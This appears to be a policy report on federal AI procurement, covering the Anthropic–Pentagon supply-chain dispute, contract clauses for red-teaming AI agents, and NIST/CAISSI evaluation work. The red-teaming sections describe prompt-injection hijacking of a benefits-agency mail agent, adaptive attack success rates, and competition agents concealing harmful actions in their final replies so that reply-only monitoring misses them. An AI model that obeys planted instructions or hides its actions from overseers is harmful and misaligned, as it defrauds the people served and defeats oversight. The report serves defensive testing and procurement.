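In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar language go into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

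Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was over who should set the limits. Hegseth objected to a vendor having a veto over the military. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

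At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

#### The designation

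Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On March 3, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

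Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and had become increasingly hostile in the press. He later said the company had told officials to call for permission if they needed an exception to its limits. Yet on March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

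#### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
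| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

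Lin paid particular attention to testing. The Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Michael's memo and the other official records contained no explanation of why those tests would fail to find hidden biases or a decline in performance.

The D.C. Circuit majority took a broader view of risk, holding that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterward, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had no less restrictive option and treated its failure to follow the required procedures as harmless. It also concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

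According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The refusals came from the commercial model at the CDC, and Anthropic resolved the problem. The statement about the operation was a comment by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

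Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as the other statute did, and the majority did not suggest that Anthropic had any.

#### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive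 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The FASCSA designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to treat it as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. According to Mondaq, they do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The California injunction still blocks the other designation and related agency actions.

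#### Loosening a developer's restrictions

The government's best argument is about reliability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wrote that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander cannot rely on software that might refuse an order. The same concern applies to contractors, because a model in a contractor's targeting software could refuse as easily as one the Pentagon bought itself.

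But the concern justifies buying another model much more than it justifies punishing the company that made this one. Lin did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth's original order went far beyond the concern about reliability, since a military contractor that used Claude to answer its own customers' emails would not endanger an operation.

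The uncertainty about what a model might do is also real. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of competitors' models, so this uncertainty alone cannot justify excluding only Anthropic.

The dispute shows that federal purchasing can lead a developer to remove restrictions as well as add them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions under pressure from one customer, before any court or legislature became involved. It kept two despite the risk of losing billions of dollars, so the pressure had a limit, at least for this company. GSA's March draft for civilian contracts included a similar demand that developers allow any lawful use, which GSA later narrowed.

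The D.C. Circuit ruling also creates a problem for testing. The majority treated refusals, which a red team would usually count in a model's favor, as evidence that the model might fail the military. A vendor that expects its test results to be read this way has a reason to weaken its safeguards or to share less about them. An agency could reduce this risk by stating in the solicitation which requests the model should refuse and which it must answer.

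### Small vendors and competition

Large developers can spread the cost of compliance over many sales. If a red-team exercise cost $300,000, it would add 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million contract but 30% to the cost of a $1 million contract. PSC warned that the compliance burden of GSA's June draft could fall disproportionately on small businesses. If small businesses stop bidding, agencies will have fewer products to choose from and less power to demand good terms from the remaining vendors.

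Small firms also have less control over the technology. Suppose a company with twenty employees builds the benefits agency's chatbot on a large developer's model. The agency may ask how the model was configured, but the developer's standard contract may not entitle the company to an answer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made this complaint about the June draft on behalf of companies that sell commercial products to the government. It said that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model, so they cannot guarantee the model's neutrality, stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, or force the provider to reveal the model's intermediate steps.

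The Coalition proposed a safe harbor that would protect a contractor from liability if it failed to comply because the model's provider refused to cooperate. The contractor would have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to obtain the information or commitments it needed from the provider. The Coalition also worried that contracting officers would add the clause to broad contracts as a precaution, so it wanted them to document first that a model would process government data. The phased start that PSC requested would also give smaller firms more time to renegotiate with their suppliers.

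GSA's final clause has a narrower scope, which is close to what the Coalition wanted. But the prime contractor is still responsible for compliance, even when it is a small firm that cannot inspect the model.

A full safe harbor would solve that problem for the contractor but create a worse one for the agency. If the developer refused to provide test results, the contractor could point to the refusal, and neither would have to give the agency the results. A better compromise would protect contractors that disclose before award what their provider will not supply. The agency could then test the model itself, accept the missing information or choose another bidder.

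## What a requirement to test and red-team AI has to specify

A right to test an AI system, or a vendor's duty to test it, achieves little unless the contract describes the test. If the contract says only "The contractor shall red-team the system before delivery," a vendor could comply by having two employees type hostile questions for an afternoon. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from such specifications, as they disclose.

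Suppose the benefits agency now buys an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act. The agent reads incoming mail, opens the sender's file, drafts a reply and enters changes, such as a new bank account, for a caseworker to approve. Anyone can write to the agency, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a letter. If the agent carries out the instruction, the attacker has hijacked it.

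A testing clause for this purchase would have nine fields. The entries below are illustrations, and their numbers are not recommendations.

| Field | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| Object | The agent as configured for the agency, including its filters, tools and permissions and the caseworker's approval |
| Threat model | An outsider who can only send mail, knows which product the agency uses, and wants a payment or a file |
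| Access | A full copy of the system with invented applicants, plus the log of the agent's actions |
| Method | Automated attacks that adapt to the agent's responses, then two weeks of human testing |
| Effort | 100 scenarios with up to 300 attempts at each, by testers whom the agency approves |
| Pass mark | No payment redirected and no file sent out; the agent follows a planted instruction in at most 10 scenarios; it handles 98% of honest letters correctly |
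| Results | Full record to the agency, the vendor and the model's developer; a summary to other agencies |
| Duty to fix | Ten days for serious flaws, with the affected function off in the meantime; 60 days for others |
| Retest | After a new model, tool, permission or source of mail; after a successful attack; otherwise every six months |

### What the testers attack

The agency first has to choose whether to test the model alone, the system as configured with the agency's filters, tools and permissions, or the whole workflow, including the scanner that turns paper into text and the caseworker who approves a new bank account. The model might follow a planted instruction, but the attack could still fail because the caseworker phones the applicant.

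If the clause does not name what must be tested, the vendor will probably hand over results for the bare model, because it already has them. Those results may make the product look less secure than it is. For example, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports attacks on several of Google's Gemini models with their usual defenses switched off, and a product with its filters on might do better. Another vendor might test its product with a filter that the agency has not bought, and the agency's version would then do worse than the report suggests.

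Even the file format can affect whether a model detects an attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same web pages in three text formats and asked whether each page contained a planted instruction. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best single format, but 87.7% in at least one of the three formats. A test on clean text files is therefore weak evidence about an agent that reads scanned letters.

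The threat model describes the attacker whom the testers imitate, including what they want, know and can reach. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the mail agent, the answer might be a fraudster who wants someone else's pension and can only send letters. A dishonest caseworker who can type instructions to the agent poses a different threat, which needs its own test.

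The type of attacker a test assumes can change the measured success rate severalfold. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an average success rate of 5.7% for attacks typed directly into a chat and 27.1% for attacks planted in material that the agent read. If the clause doesn't specify a threat model, the mail agent's vendor could test only typed attacks, report the lower rate and leave the agency's main risk untested.

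The attacker's knowledge matters too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real outsiders seldom know that much, so the researchers treat the participants' success rates as an upper limit for an attack in a single exchange. However, each attempt ended with the agent's reply, whereas a fraudster who receives an unhelpful letter can write back.

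Access covers which version of the system the testers receive and how much of its workings they can see. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an early version without safeguards helps a developer learn what a model can do, but it is harder to use, may not show the model's full abilities and does not behave like the finished product. An agency worried about dangerous capabilities would therefore want a fully trained model with only its safeguards removed. To test the security of its own mail, the benefits agency needs a complete copy of its configured system, safeguards included, before any real letter goes in. If the contract does not specify access, the testers may get an ordinary customer account that locks them out after a few suspicious requests, and they will learn little else about the system.

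### How hard the testers try

Attacks can come from people, programs or both, and can follow a fixed list or adapt to the system's responses. A vendor that is free to choose will tend to favor fixed lists because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. Fixed lists also tend to produce the most favorable results.

The Commerce Department's AI testing center demonstrated this in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank. The strongest attack already known hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The center's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed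 the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They replayed planted instructions, most of them from real websites, against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks, depending on the agent. When a program revised each failed attack based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%. A clause that accepts testing against a fixed list of attacks would let a vendor report the lower range. The clause should instead require adaptive attacks, and the agency should keep some of its scenarios secret so that vendors cannot train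 their models to pass them.

Effort includes the number of attempts and the skill of whoever makes them. Kurakin and colleagues varied both while keeping the target the same. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent had one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker planted text to make it do something unrelated. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in teams to find text that succeeded. The target in each row below was Gemini 4 Argon.

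| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |

A vendor could truthfully report any of these figures as the result of automated red-teaming, so the clause has to specify the number of attempts and set a minimum standard for the attacker. For example, it could require the strongest attacking model the testers can lawfully obtain on the day of the test.

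The agency has to set a stopping point for testing, because testers may keep finding new problems indefinitely. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, successful attacks on every model kept increasing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of leveling off. The main constraint on how much testing to require is money. At full budget, the Gemini tests allowed up to 32,000 queries to the target. Ahmad and colleagues warn that campaigns with outside experts also take a lot of staff time, which smaller organizations may not have. If the agency sets the amount of testing without considering its cost, only the largest vendors may bid.

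The mix of testers also matters. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a pilot with NIST that enrolled 457 members of the public to attack a meal planner, a travel adviser and a television guide. They argue that developers' own teams are often too uniform and favor the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. A large public group can correct for that, but few of its members could attack a payment system. To test the mail agent, the agency would want both security specialists and investigators who know how people steal benefits.

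Human testers' findings can also make later tests cheaper. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts to build automated evaluations it could rerun. A clause could require the same, so that every retest begins with the attacks that worked before.

### What counts as a pass

A clause that limits successful attacks has to define what counts as success. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human competitors succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's legitimate one, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's task. Comparing the two success rates directly would therefore understate how well the human competitors did.

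The later Gray Swan competition also defined a successful attack strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its final reply to the user. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but the official attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the requirement for the reply. For the benefits agency, a stolen pension is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so the agency should count every harmful action as a successful attack and record concealment separately.

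A score for detecting attacks is also a poor substitute for testing whether an agent resists them. Chen and colleagues asked models whether a page contained a planted instruction and, separately, had them carry out a task on the same page. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed the instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked. A vendor could therefore report a high detection score for an agent that still follows planted instructions.

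Specifying the unit for the success rate is just as important. Participants in the 2025 competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded, a rate of about 3.4%. The organizers instead divided successes by user sessions, which gave an average of 12.7%. If they had measured the share of forbidden behavior types that attackers caused at least once, the figure would have been 100% for every model. A clause that requires "a success rate below 5%" without naming the unit would let a vendor choose whichever unit makes compliance easiest.

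#### The statistics of 300 failed attacks

Suppose the testers try 300 letters in a single scenario, redirecting a pension, and all 300 fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each letter independently has a probability *p* of success, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

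The agency could then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such letters would succeed. But if each letter had a 1% chance, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the attempts were independent. The true rate might be far below 1%, but 300 failures are too few to show it. To be equally confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

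These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that testers draw on the same methods as the future attacker, but neither assumption holds for real attempts.

Testers reuse ideas. Suppose the 300 letters are 10 ideas in 30 wordings each, and the agent reacts the same way to every wording of an idea. The agency has then in effect run 10 tests, and the upper bound is 26%. A vendor can produce thousands of rewordings in an hour, so a large number of attempts proves little unless the clause also requires variety.

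Dependence can also work in the defender's favor. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so CAISI repeated its attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 tries would have been practically certain. The attacks must therefore have failed almost every time in some cases and succeeded quickly in others.

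The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the later competition, were similarly uneven. About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts against it succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 target behaviors and each had the same chance of success, attackers would have caused about 30 behaviors at least once, but they caused only 13. An average can therefore look excellent even when most of the successful attacks cause the action the agency fears most. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and it recommended looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

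The difference between the testers' methods and the attacker's is more serious, because more attempts of the same type cannot fix it. A 1% bound from a fixed list applies only to letters like those on the list. Real attackers learn from each failure and can borrow from one another. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the ones that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor could therefore get a clean result by testing with attacks developed against a weak model. A single good attack on a strong model might also work against several agencies' systems.

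#### A usable pass mark

An agency can therefore more safely treat a pass mark as a count under fixed conditions, such as the number of scenarios that approved testers broke within 300 attempts each. It should not read the mark as the probability of future harm. This count lets the agency compare bidders and check whether an update has weakened the system. The right limit depends on what competing products achieve, so the agency would do well to run a trial before writing the limit into a solicitation.

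The limit can also vary with the harm. In the table at the start of this section, the agent may follow a planted instruction in up to 10 of the 100 scenarios, but no payment may go to the wrong account and no file may leave the agency. The model alone probably could not meet the stricter limit, but the whole system might if the payment software rejects any new bank account until a caseworker has called the applicant.

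A pass mark also has to cover ordinary work. An agent that treated every letter as an attack would be impossible to hijack, but it wouldn't reply to any applicants. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score of the general-purpose models, yet it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, an office that receives 1,000 honest letters a day would have to check about 140 to 150 of them by hand.

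### Results, repairs and retests

If the clause does not say what the vendor must hand over, the agency may receive a one-page letter stating that the testers found no critical problems. Ahmad and colleagues describe more useful records, in which testers commonly give the exact input and output for each finding, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. With these records, agency staff can repeat an attack and judge for themselves whether the problem is critical.

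Such a record is also a set of instructions for attacking the system, so the agency has to limit who sees it. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full competition data to the British and American government institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. They published only 95 successful attacks, all against a Qwen model, and none of these worked on any closed model. The benefits agency could do the same. The model's developer needs the details even if it has no contract with the agency, because it may be the only company able to retrain the model. Other agencies need at least the version tested, the conditions and the counts, and the contract must give the government the right to share these so that agencies don't each pay for the same test.

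Red-teaming improves security only if someone acts on the findings. Majumdar and colleagues call it "performative" if an organization does not track the problems, rank them by risk, reduce them and verify that the repairs have not caused new ones, though they do not expect the organization to repair everything. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise predicts that automated red-teaming will have to provide traceable links between findings and fixes. A contract can set repair deadlines based on severity. It also has to specify who pays for repairs, because a vendor with a fixed price and no duty to repair has good reason to dispute every finding.

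The agency should not prescribe the type of repair. Retraining a model can take months, and the vendor may not be able to do it. A filter is quicker but may catch only the wording the testers used. The best repair is often to remove a permission. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST listed this principle, "least privilege", among the measures organizations already use to secure agents. If the mail agent can open only the file of the person who wrote the letter, a planted request for a neighbor's file fails even if the model acts on it.

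Testers need to rerun an attack more than once to check a repair. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same unrepaired models, many failed the second time. Against the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. If an attack works half the time, an unrepaired system has a 50% chance of passing one rerun, but only about a 3% chance of passing all five if testers run it five times. The testers should also try new variants, because a vendor may have blocked only the original wording. The government's testers beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new attacks after it had become much better at resisting the old ones.

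The clause also has to list the events that trigger a retest. Replacing the model is one, but smaller changes can matter as much. An agent that handled paper letters safely might fail once it reads email attachments, and an agent that could only draft replies becomes more dangerous when it can send them. The seven-day change notice in GSA's clause could trigger some retests, but the agency itself adds tools, permissions and sources of mail, so it needs its own list of triggers for those changes.

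Some retests should happen even if the product hasn't changed. Against the same target model, the attackers running on Gemini Flash models broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, while the stronger Gemini 4 Argon broke 13. A clause that required retests only after product changes would have let the earlier clean result stand. Retesting at a fixed interval solves this, as does a right to retest when a more capable attacking model or a new class of attack appears.

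A full campaign after every minor update would be too expensive. The agency could rerun the stored attacks automatically after each update and use human testers only for major changes and the six-month test. It also needs a version number for every component to know whether the system its caseworkers are using is the one in the report.

### Whether red-teaming can prove that a system is secure

Even a well-specified search cannot prove that no flaws remain, and practitioners accept this. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is no "panacea", and Kennedy and colleagues that it is no "silver bullet". The problem is worse for language models than for a door lock or a password form because the models take ordinary language as input, and nobody can list everything a person might write.

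Results so far give no reason to expect that a serious search for vulnerabilities will find none. Attackers beat every model in both Gray Swan competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes security evaluation as a "continuously moving target" because real attackers keep adapting to new defenses. If the benefits agency required a model that no tester could hijack, it would have to reject every bidder or accept a weak test, and vendors would compete to find the least capable testers.

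A contract can require steps that the agency can check, including a search for attacks at a stated level of effort, a record of what the testers tried, repairs by a deadline, and monitoring once the system is in use. None of these steps proves that the agent is secure, but the official who signs the authorization to operate can see which attacks failed, which succeeded, and what the vendor did about them. That is much better than the vendor's assurance alone, and the vendor is in breach if it skips a step.

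The reply has a weakness, because a vendor can document a poor search as neatly as a good one. An agency that checks only the paperwork would reward long reports. The method and effort fields therefore matter more than the length of the record, and someone on the agency's side has to be able to tell a strong tester from a weak one. Ahmad and colleagues add that red-teaming needs external thresholds and ways of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers, neither of which a developer can credibly supply for itself.

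Monitoring can fail in a similar way. In the later Gray Swan competition, 8,648 attacks succeeded, and the rules for nearly all of them required the agent's final reply to hide what it had done. A caseworker who reads only the agent's replies would miss such an attack. The monitoring duty should therefore cover the log of actions, such as the audit trail that GSA's clause requires. Testers can add any real attack that monitoring catches to the stored set for the next retest.

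The agency does not have to rely on the model's resistance to prevent the worst outcomes. An agent with no permission to change bank accounts cannot change one, whatever instruction a letter contains. Testers still have to verify that the agent lacks this permission and that no other tool lets it change accounts. This is a conventional security check on a limited number of tools and accounts, and it is much easier to complete than a search through every possible letter.

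## What an AI evaluation ecosystem needs, and the government's part in it

The benefits agency could complete its testing clause and still have nobody to run the test. It would need an agreed way to count broken scenarios, a stock of attacks that vendors have never seen, people who can invent new ones, and a reason to trust those people. A benefits agency cannot build all this for one purchase, so it depends on an evaluation ecosystem, the institutions and materials that make tests possible and credible. The federal government supplies much of that ecosystem.

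### The parts and how they connect

Measurement science comes first, because a score is useful only if someone has shown what it measures. For the mail agent, researchers would have to show that a second team repeating the test would get the agent to fail in about as many scenarios, and that an agent that resists invented letters also resists real ones. Standards bodies can then agree on a method and publish it, so that an agency can name it in a contract and use it to compare bidders. If they agree before the science is ready, every contract will cite the same unreliable test.

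To apply the method, testers also need a test set, which is a collection of tasks or attacks with a rule for scoring the results. Somebody has to maintain it, because developers may train on published tasks and old tasks may be too easy for newer models. Secret tasks, unreleased models and any test that could produce a working cyberweapon need a secure facility. The facility needs skilled testers, and an agency without its own specialists cannot judge their skill, so it relies on accreditation by a higher body.

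Developers are more likely to share an unreleased model, or let someone attack it, if they know the testers are competent and discreet. Access lets the testers examine the version that agencies will use. If that version later fails in service, an incident report can show which attack they missed, and whoever maintains the test set can add that attack to it. All of this needs funding every year, since a grant for a new test set does not pay for its upkeep.

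A weakness in one part of the ecosystem can make the other parts much less useful. A well-funded team without special access to a model can test it only as a customer would, and a team with full access but an outdated test set may report that a weak system is strong.

### What the AI Action Plan recommended

In July 2025, the White House made an evaluation ecosystem part of its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan said regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI (copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It then recommended five actions, none of which would make test results a condition of federal purchases. NIST (2026) described its work on these actions in a March briefing, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the whole plan as of August 27.

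| Recommended action | What agencies had done |
|---|---|
| Publish guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations | NIST released draft guidelines on automated evaluations |
| Support the science of measuring AI | NIST published work on evaluation statistics and on AI agents that cheat in tests |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers | NIST ran a series of public webinars |
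| Invest in testbeds for trying out AI in secure, real-world settings | The National Science Foundation funded testbeds for agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems |
| Convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop new measurement methods | More than 290 organizations belonged to the consortium, which NIST planned to "re-envision" |

The third action shows how an agency can appear to make progress without giving testers what they need. More than 1,700 people registered for NIST's March webinar on international AI standards. A lecture to an audience that size may inform the public, but it gives agency staff little chance to tell each other about tests that went wrong.

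The Wilson Center found that the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partially implemented 54. Work continued on nine, and there was too little public evidence to verify the other 33. The Center found the strongest record where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Evaluation follows the same pattern, with agencies producing drafts and reports faster than they have established lasting budgets or a way to use the results.

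### The NIST documents a contract could cite

An agency can make a voluntary NIST document binding by citing it in a contract. The agency then has to know whether an assessor could check compliance with it or whether the document only describes good practice.

| Document | Status in March 2026 | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, on automated evaluations | Draft, with comments due by March 31 | Whether a report explains a test well enough for others to repeat it |
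| AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluations | Published | Whether the testers analyzed their results soundly |
| AI 800-4, on monitoring after deployment | Published | Very little, because it surveys current practices and problems |
| Control overlays for AI | Draft outline, published in January | Whether particular protections are in place, once NIST finishes the text |
| Cyber AI Profile | In development | Whether an organization has addressed each type of risk |

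The control overlays are the most testable of these. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems, to particular uses of AI. If a control limits who may copy a model's weights, an assessor can log in with an ordinary account and try to copy them. But passing such checks, like passing the certification for defense contractors, would not show whether the mail agent obeys a planted instruction.

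The Cyber AI Profile will apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing an organization's AI, using AI for defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. An agency could use it to plan its security program, but two vendors could follow it and end up with very different defenses.

AI 800-2 comes closest to addressing the mail agent's main risk because it concerns tests of what a model does. It aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. A vendor could follow it and report its results well even if its agent failed half the time, so the agency would still have to choose the attacks and the pass mark itself.

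NIST also planned guidelines on the security of AI agents, after receiving about 400 responses to its request for information. The guidelines might eventually suit the mail agent better than anything in the table. NIST has since issued an initial draft of SP 800-239 for protecting model weights. The Wilson Center describes it as an analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centers, with some basic recommendations.

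Drafts can change between the solicitation and the award, so a contract should cite a dated version. It should also do so for NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, because the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision was still pending in March.

### CAISSI and its access to models

The government's AI testing center, part of NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). President Trump had directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

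In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the center industry's main government contact for AI testing and put it in charge of evaluating American and foreign systems, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The center also conducts unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, coordinates with other agencies, and makes voluntary agreements with developers.

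Those agreements matter because an ordinary customer cannot test a model before release and may lose its account for attacking one afterward. NIST told its audience in March that the center's memoranda of understanding, signed with leading developers among others, provide three things:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment
- confidential sharing of results, so that developers can improve their safeguards
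- a waiver of terms of service, so that testers may try to get around the safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the center during the Biden administration. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also submit new models before release. Within a week it removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal left other agencies without a public account of what the companies had promised, though it does not show that the companies withdrew.

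The center can also draw on specialists from elsewhere in government through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force it chairs. Members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The task force can find the virologists that the benefits agency lacks, but it distributes its findings to the national security community, so a civilian buyer might never see them.

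### How CAISSI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro

A government evaluation can provide a check on a vendor's own figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's published results put its open-weight V4 Pro model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then around two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

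The testers chose their benchmarks, or standard test sets, before seeing the results, so they could not select the ones that made the model look bad. Because the weights were public, they could run the model on rented cloud computers without DeepSeek's help. They used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced its score on one science benchmark to check their setup. They then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including these six:

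| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in existing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
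| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |

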